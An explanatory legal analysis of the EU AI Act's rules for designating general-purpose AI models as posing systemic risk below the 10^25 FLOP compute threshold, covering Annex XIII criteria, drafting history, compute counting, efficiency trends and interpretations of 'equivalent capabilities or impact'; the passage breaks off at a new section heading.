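# How the European Commission can designate AI models as posing systemic risk below the AI Act's compute threshold

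## The AI Act's compute presumption and the designation route beside it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern finished AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, and they are stricter for riskier uses. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which companies build such systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the Union market has some documentation and transparency duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risks the models create, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

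Whether a model falls into that stricter category depends, in most cases, on how much computation was used to train it. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that qualify it for the category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary calculations a computer performs on real numbers). This total, known as training compute, does not measure what the model can do, so the Act also lets the European Commission, the Union's executive, place a particular model in the category by an individual decision called designation. Designation matters most for models below the threshold.

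### The definitions

Point 63 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the model reaches the market. It covers models that anyone can download for free as well as those that customers rent through a paid interface, and the developer counts as a provider in either case. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before any release.

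Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard contains no figure and rises whenever the leading models improve, so an unchanged model that met it two years ago may fall well short today.

Under point 65, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that link the model's developer to the users of the final product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples from the Act's preamble: easier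 development of chemical or biological weapons, problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

Under the definition, a model's reach can make a risk significant, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. A mediocre model with a vast number of users therefore fits the part about reach better than the part about capabilities. This tension recurs throughout the law on designation.

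### How a model enters the category

*Article 51* sets out two conditions, either of which is enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Under point (a) of its first paragraph, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a). The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative (ex officio) or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts that advises the Commission's AI Office.

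The second paragraph of the article sets out the compute presumption, which works as a rule of evidence for point (a). A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, with no benchmark required. The provider must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. *Recital 111*, part of the preamble that explains the article, says that the count is cumulative and includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work intended to improve the model before deployment.

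A model can meet point (a) without exceeding the compute threshold. The law presumes that models above the threshold have high-impact capabilities, but makes no presumption either way about models below it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, and it equals the leading models on suitable tests. The model meets point (a) and must be classified as posing systemic risk even without a Commission decision, because the article requires classification when a model meets "any" of its conditions and only point (b) depends on such a decision. Its provider would have the same duty to notify as the provider of a model ten times as expensive to train.

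This part of point (a) is weak in practice because Article 51 does not name the benchmarks, set a passing score or specify who evaluates the model. A provider below the threshold has to judge for itself whether its model matches the best models, and it has an interest in concluding that it does not. Designation allows the Commission to decide the question itself.

Summaries of the Act often leave out this distinction. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), an overview for the American research organisation RAND, describes 10^25 FLOP as the current definition of the high-impact threshold and designation as the way to reach models below it. This is a fair account of how the system is likely to operate, and the overview is right that designation does not depend on the compute count. As a statement of the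 law, however, it is too narrow, because a model can meet point (a) with less compute, and point (b) covers an equivalent "impact" as well as capabilities.

In explaining this arrangement, Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold", which the Commission can adjust as technology changes. Individual decisions are there "to complement this system". The Commission has said more specifically that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes or work through a task in many steps, and it may add nothing to the training compute total.

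*Recital 113*, another passage of the preamble, copied by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a more practical reason for designation. The Commission may discover a model that meets the requirements but that it did not know about, or whose provider failed to notify it, and it needs the power to act in those cases too. In Recital 111, by contrast, designation makes up for a weakness in the compute measure itself.

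### The seven criteria

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission "shall take into account" the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces in full. The table summarizes the criteria. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words or other data on which it trains.

| Point | Criterion | Measures and examples in the annex |
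|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set | Number of tokens |
| (c) | Training compute | FLOP, or a combination of variables such as estimated cost, time or energy use |
| (d) | Input and output modalities | Text to text, text to image, multi-modality; state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality; specific types of data such as biological sequences |
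| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy, scalability, access to tools |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | Presumed once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No figure |

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which gives the Commission wide discretion but also obliges it to consider evidence against designation. Training compute is one of the criteria, so a provider contesting a designation can cite its model's low training compute. Only point (f) contains a numerical threshold. Meeting it establishes that a model has a high impact on the market due to its reach, but does not by itself classify the model as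 posing systemic risk. The Commission can specify and update the criteria through a delegated act, a general rule that Parliament or the Council can block.

### What membership costs a provider

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, sets the baseline duties for providers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

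Providers in the systemic-risk category have further duties under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the text in force since July 2026:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use.
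- They must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- They must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

Until a harmonised European standard exists, a provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The duties are the same whether the model entered the category through the compute presumption, a benchmark result or designation. The Act does not reduce them for a small developer whose model the Commission has designated.

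Entering the systemic-risk category adds more duties for open-source developers than for closed-model developers. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the first two baseline duties, which are to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A model with downloadable parameters therefore does not qualify if its licence forbids modification. The exemption ends when the model enters the systemic-risk category, so the developer takes on both documentation duties as well as those in Article 55. A closed-model developer already has the documentation duties and takes on only those in Article 55. Both developers already owe the copyright policy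 and the training summary.

### How the designation clause came about

The wording of Article 51(1)(b) makes more sense in the light of an earlier draft. Both the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament had added rules on general-purpose AI to the Commission's original proposal, the Council for systems and the Parliament for "foundation models". In late November 2023 the Council's presidency circulated a compromise, which survives in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It contained three ways into the category where the final law has two:

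- high-impact capabilities, which the draft presumed above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure in the final law;
- a significant impact on the internal market due to reach, which the draft presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- a decision by the AI Office that a model had "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)".

In that draft, "capabilities" corresponds to the first item and "impact" to the second. Reach alone could also have brought a model into the category without any decision, and its provider would have had two weeks to notify.

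The final negotiations opened on 6 December. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models, but according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and the negotiators agreed on the subject within the first 22 hours. They lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. A model's reach would no longer automatically classify it as posing systemic risk, but the Commission could take it into account. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, citing a document on the deal, reported that the Commission could designate models based on the size of the data set, the 10,000 business users or the number of end-users. Experts told Deutsch that only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically cross the compute threshold.

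In its questions and answers on the deal, available as EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission said the threshold probably also covered Google DeepMind's Gemini. It described FLOP as "a first proxy" for capability. It also said a model could pose systemic risk because it was "very capable or widely used", and named the number of users and the degree of autonomy as possible grounds for designation. So the Commission did not regard compute as the only test, even in the week it announced the agreement.

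The negotiators dropped the separate condition on reach but kept the word "impact", which had referred to it. In Algolia's *Title-Viiia-General-Purpose-Ai-Models*, an unofficial edition of the provisional agreement, the clause covers a model with "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of point a)", although point (a) concerns capabilities alone. The final version added the reference to Annex XIII but kept the mismatch, which is one source of the dispute over what has to be equivalent to what. Recital 111 also retains part of the older scheme, as it still mentions significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

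### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V, which contains the classification rules, the designation power and the duties of providers, applies from 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, applies later, from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. Smith and colleagues put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. If the Commission designated one of these older models before then, the model would be classified as posing systemic risk before its provider had to comply.

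The Commission could designate a model on its own initiative from August 2025, but the scientific panel's qualified alert procedure and the Commission's powers to investigate model providers began to apply only in August 2026. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, governs the alerts. It belongs to Chapter IX, which also contains the investigative powers and was not among the parts of the Act that applied early.

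*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the rules on general-purpose models. None of its 43 amending points to the Act alters Articles 51 to 55, Article 90 or Annex XIII, and the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure for notification and designation, shows no amendments. The Omnibus changed only one paragraph in Chapter V, Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which covered one or two models in December 2023, is still in force.

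## How a model trained below the threshold can match one above it

One clear advantage of training compute as a legal test is that a developer knows the figure, at least roughly, before training begins, whereas benchmark results are available only once the model is finished. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists other advantages. Outsiders can check the figure against hardware records without seeing the model, and because computation is expensive, a high figure points to the developers with the largest budgets. Compute also tracks capability to some extent. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of text.

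Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They add that the filter need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate the models it misses. Compute is much less useful for measuring what a particular model can do, and it has become less so since negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold.

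### What raises capability besides a larger training run

Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. A better architecture or optimisation method lets them reach the same performance with fewer operations, and they can reuse it in every later model. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, run only part of their network for each token, so processing a token takes fewer operations than in a conventional model with the same number of parameters.

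Better data has a similar effect. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems on which a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. In 2023 Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training and raised the model's score from 45% to 68%. Small models like this still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so a gain on one benchmark overstates the gain in general capability.

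Reinforcement learning after pretraining has probably weakened the link more than either. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as solving a problem or writing a program, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses what this means for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on the article, says that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. It also says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had equal losses but scored 127 and 142.5, and that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but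 scored 137, below o1.

Pretraining loss does not reflect the compute used for reinforcement learning, which providers have to count under the Act, so these figures do not show how much compute the extra capability required. The additional compute can be modest, though. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025.

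A developer can also transfer capability from one model to another by distillation, without repeating the first model's training. A strong "teacher" model produces answers, or probabilities for each possible next token, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them.

Some of a model's capability comes from computation during use. OpenAI's o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and models of this type generally do better on hard problems when they have more time to reason. Scaffolding can improve results further by having a model make several attempts and check them. Two copies of the same model can therefore perform quite differently despite having identical training compute.

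### What a provider has to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), or GPAI Guidelines, are not binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act. In an annex on training compute, the Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updated its parameters, and gives examples of what to include and what to leave out. The table applies these examples to the sources of capability described above.

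| Source of capability | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | The model's own training | Exploratory research that taught staff how to train more efficiently |
| Better data | Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is public; failed experiments with synthetic data |
| Reinforcement learning | Computation that updates the model's parameters | Training the auxiliary models that score its attempts |
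| Distillation | Training the student; generating non-public data with the teacher | Training the teacher |
| Computation during use | Nothing | All of it, since Recital 111 covers only work before deployment |

The Commission requires developers to count the computation used to generate samples they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. The total excludes computation for safety testing and other purely diagnostic work.

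The widest gap in how compute is counted concerns distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's output. Suppose a developer owns a teacher with 500 billion parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating 1 trillion tokens of text with it, at roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 10^24 FLOP. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text. The student's official total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, because it includes generating the text but not training the teacher. Yet the student's abilities depend partly on that earlier training run, which used 25 times as much compute as the official total. If the developer made the teacher's text public, generating it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

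If the developer had started from the teacher's parameters instead of its outputs, the total would have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer merges or builds into a new model. The compute used to train a large open-weight model therefore counts towards the total when another company fine-tunes that model, but not when it distils it.

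Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. They intend this as a check on under-reporting, but it could also identify distilled models whose providers have counted their compute correctly.

The measurement itself is rough. A provider can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. For many conventional language models it can instead use the approximation

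C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this formula a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission lets providers choose the method for estimating training compute and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. But Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could be estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, so the choice of method can decide whether the presumption applies to a model near the threshold.

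### How quickly the required compute falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly training becomes more efficient. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of additional compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family isolated k, because models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

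If the compute required for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first needed F₀ FLOP will need only the threshold amount, 10^25 FLOP, after an estimated ln(F₀/10^25) / ln g years. At the sixfold rate, a capability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would get there in ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3, years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 5 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP |
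|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 40-fold | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |

The other rows matter because the central estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold gain each year, depending on which Llama generation they used. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

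They also left out distilled models, so the table does not cover what may be the least compute-intensive way to reach a given capability. Because they lacked data, they assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, mixture-of-experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. The assumption is a serious problem for predictions about very small models, but probably a smaller one for models just below the Act's threshold, whose training compute is within about a factor of ten of a 10^26 run.

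More importantly, the table describes a fixed level of capability, while the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, which keep improving. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, of which better methods at constant compute accounted for only about 0.3. The remaining 0.25 came from larger training runs. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which fits the four- to five-fold growth that Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024.

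In the 1.3 years it takes for a capability that once required 10^26 FLOP to become achievable with 10^25, the leading models gain about 0.7 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the same scale. By then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match the old leader but remains well behind the new ones. Whether the Commission can still call it equivalent is a legal question.

How far a model below the threshold lags behind the leaders' models depends on how much compute the leaders use. If two developers have equally good methods, a tenfold difference in compute produces a gap of k ln 10, or 0.39 points, which is about eight months of progress for the leaders. A hundredfold difference amounts to about 17 months, and a threefold difference to only four. A model below the threshold could match the leaders' models if its developer had better methods, distilled one of their models, or made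 up the difference by using more compute when the model runs. It would come close without any of these if the leaders' training runs were small.

### How much compute the leading models use

Large developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that leading models used about 100 times that amount, or roughly 10^27 FLOP.

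Four days later Anthropic disclosed a much lower figure for its own models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported from Kaplan's article. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

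In a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26.

Anthropic has not said that any of these models used less than 10^25 FLOP, so none is a known example of a leading model that escapes the European presumption. McCandlish's other remarks suggest that several used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point in California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because, in the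 company's view, it trains models more efficiently than they do.

The disclosure matters for designation because it narrows the estimated gap between the threshold and the compute used to train the best models. A rival trained just below 10^25 FLOP with equally good methods would be about 17 months behind the best models if they used 10^27 FLOP, but at most eight months behind any that used less than 10^26. Few rivals may have equally good methods, and because k is uncertain, the eight-month figure could be anywhere from six to ten. Even so, a capable model below the threshold is more plausible than Sacks's figure would suggest.

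Meanwhile, the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown well beyond the one or two that existed in December 2023. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts it at more than 30 in May 2026, a figure it attributes to the research group Epoch AI. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The presumption therefore applies to a growing number of models that are no longer among the best, while an efficient developer may be able to approach the performance of the best models without reaching the threshold.

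### Changing the threshold by delegated act

The Commission can change the compute threshold without new legislation. Under Article 51(3) in the Commission's consolidated text, it "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It can also use delegated acts to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities.

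Article 52(4) gives the European Commission a separate power over the Annex XIII criteria, but its wording is weaker. The Commission "is empowered" to act but has no duty to do so. It could, for example, specify which benchmarks it will consider under point (e) or set a figure for the number of end-users under point (g).

Article 97 limits both powers. They run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can revoke them at any time. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, and an objection from either stops the act. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 over the full six months.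 EU law also confines delegated acts to the non-essential elements of a law, so the Commission could hardly use one to replace the capability standard itself.

In 2026 the Commission considered using the first power and put the second aside. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and the systemic-risk criteria among its lower-priority items. Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and national governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

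Updating the threshold is difficult partly because there are arguments both for lowering it and for raising it. If the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, but if it is to find the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. The Act supports the second reading, because its standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models.

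Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 would cover too many models, including earlier ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the authorities to review the threshold twice a year, and suggest that it could stay one order of magnitude below the largest known training runs. They are concerned partly because the AI Office can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly.

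They made this recommendation in 2025, and Anthropic's later disclosure weakens it considerably. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier. Those that matched the best models would still belong in the systemic-risk category, but only benchmark results or a designation could establish that they do. McCandlish similarly said of American law that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models.

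Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude many older models, as intended. One is Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, whose pretraining Erben and colleagues estimate at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But it would also exclude much more capable Claude models from 2026, and the Commission would need evidence other than compute to distinguish them from older models like Llama.

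## What "capabilities or an impact equivalent" requires

A model trained below the compute threshold may be only a few months behind the most advanced models. Whether the European Commission can designate it depends on Article 51(1)(b), which in the Commission's consolidated text requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, so the comparison is with the most advanced models. The legislators did not define "equivalent", and "impact" appears in point (a) only in the phrase "high impact capabilities".

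The clause has more than one reasonable reading, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what it means. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on the Act's general-purpose AI rules, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

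### How close a model must come to the leaders

The Act and its preamble use different comparisons. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold". The threshold of 10^25 FLOP now covers more than 30 models, including some from 2024 such as Llama 3 405B. A new model that only matched Llama 3 405B would therefore satisfy the recital but fall far short of the article. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override its articles, so the stricter comparison should prevail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also uses the stricter comparison, requiring equivalence with "the most advanced models".

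Because "models" is plural, a candidate does not have to equal the single best one, but the Act does not set the size of the leading group. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, would have the authority choose a reference model on the edge of the group. Any model that scores at least as well on a combined set of benchmarks would count as having high-impact capabilities. The study leaves that choice of reference model to the authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk.

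The number of models that qualify depends heavily on which model is the reference. In a trial with 33 models, Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, and nine models, including GPT-4o itself, reached its score. Only two would have reached the score of OpenAI's o1-preview. The trial was a rough demonstration, and a technical fault gave at least one strong model a very low score, but the effect of changing the reference is clear.

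In the same trial, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 against GPT-4o's 0.99. It did slightly worse on three of the four benchmarks and eight percentage points better on the fourth, which tests mathematics. The definition of high-impact capabilities requires a model to "match or exceed" the most advanced models, and Mistral Large's combined score fell slightly short of the reference. "Equivalent" is arguably a looser word. If it meant exactly the same as "match or exceed", the capability half of point (b) would cover only models that point (a) already covers. That half would still be useful, because it lets the Commission decide a question that a provider might prefer to leave open. Allowing a small shortfall is easy to defend, since benchmark scores are imprecise, but the wording gives little support for allowing a large one.

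Falling slightly short of the standard also has large consequences because, as *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out, the systemic-risk classification is binary. The Commission cannot apply a lighter version of the duties to a general-purpose model that narrowly fails to qualify.

The gap can also be measured in months. When Hobbhahn and colleagues ran their trial in February 2025, GPT-4o was about nine months old. By July they considered o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference, and those models were then about seven and two months old, respectively. If the Commission adopted a similar standard, a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leaders' compute would probably just miss it, because it would lag by an estimated eight months.

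It is also unclear whether a model has to match the leading models at everything. Point (d) of Annex XIII mentions state-of-the-art thresholds "for each modality", which suggests that the Commission should compare an image model with the best image models rather than with the best chatbots. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models, the smallest of which took about 10^24 FLOP to train. They argue that the Commission could designate it for its capabilities in biology, provided that it counts as a general-purpose model. Although they want the law to cover ESM3, they accept that the decision would have to rest on high-impact capabilities.

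### When the leading models improve

In the GPAI Guidelines, the European Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a level that changes over time. When a provider contests the compute presumption, the Commission compares the provider's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, there is no notification, so the natural date for the comparison is the date of the decision.

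This leaves the Commission limited time to act on capability alone. If the leading group includes models up to seven months behind the best, a model that matches the best at release will drop out about seven months later unless its developer improves it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the cut-off score every six months, and accept that some models would then no longer count as having high-impact capabilities.

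Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this the "moving target problem". A model can lose its classification when competitors release better ones, even though its own risks and uses have not changed. They add that when progress stalls, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform keeps those duties even if a competitor develops better technology.

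### The argument that wide use alone is enough

Equivalent impact is harder to interpret because point (a) sets out only capabilities, with no separate impact for comparison. The word once referred to a separate condition on reach, which the negotiators deleted in December 2023. In its FAQ, the European Commission fills the gap by comparing a model's impact with that of the most advanced models. The argument that reach alone can justify designation then runs as follows:

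1. Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent capabilities "or" an equivalent impact, so a model can qualify through its impact without having equivalent capabilities.
2. The Commission has to assess impact using Annex XIII. Two of the seven criteria concern reach, and one of them, point (f), is the only criterion that mentions an impact on the market: "a high impact on the internal market due to its reach".
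3. In Recital 111, the legislators treated high-impact capabilities and significant market impact due to reach as alternative grounds for considering that a model presents systemic risks.
4. A model with ordinary capabilities can have as many users as the leading models, and therefore a comparable impact on the market.
5. The Commission can therefore designate such a model because of its reach alone.

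*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, supports the fourth step. It examines biases that matter little in one conversation but add up over millions. For example, a widely used chatbot with a slight political slant could shift public debate, and any reasonably capable language model can have such a slant. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that biased, widely used models are almost certainly causing harm already.

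Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account, but they propose it as one criterion among others and do not take the fifth step. They warn that a criterion based only on reach would bring in widely used models with weaker capabilities, burden more providers and perhaps distract from the most dangerous models.

### The objection from the definition of systemic risk

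The argument that a model's reach alone can justify designation rests on the word "impact" and mostly leaves out the term "systemic risk". Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", and Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. In that definition, reach is only one reason such a risk may significantly affect the market. On this reading, a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present a systemic risk, however many people use it.

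Recital 111 supports the view that reach can substitute for high capabilities less than it first appears to. The sentence that presents reach as an alternative begins with the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which is difficult to reconcile with that alternative. A recital also cannot change a definition in the articles.

Supporters of the reach argument can answer that Article 51(1) classifies any model that meets one of its conditions as having systemic risk, without separate proof of such a risk. They can also cite Article 52(5), under which the Commission reassesses whether a designated model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII". The annex, including its criteria on reach, may therefore be the test of systemic risk for designated models. This is a reasonable reading of Article 52 in isolation, but it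 gives "systemic risk" a different meaning in the designation procedure from the one in Article 3, whose definitions apply throughout the Act.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, because the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Their example is a leading model with near-perfect safeguards, which might present no such risk. However, when providers contest their classification, the European Commission refuses to consider safeguards as a reason for exclusion, on the grounds that the underlying risk still needs continuous assessment and mitigation.

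### Three readings of "specific"

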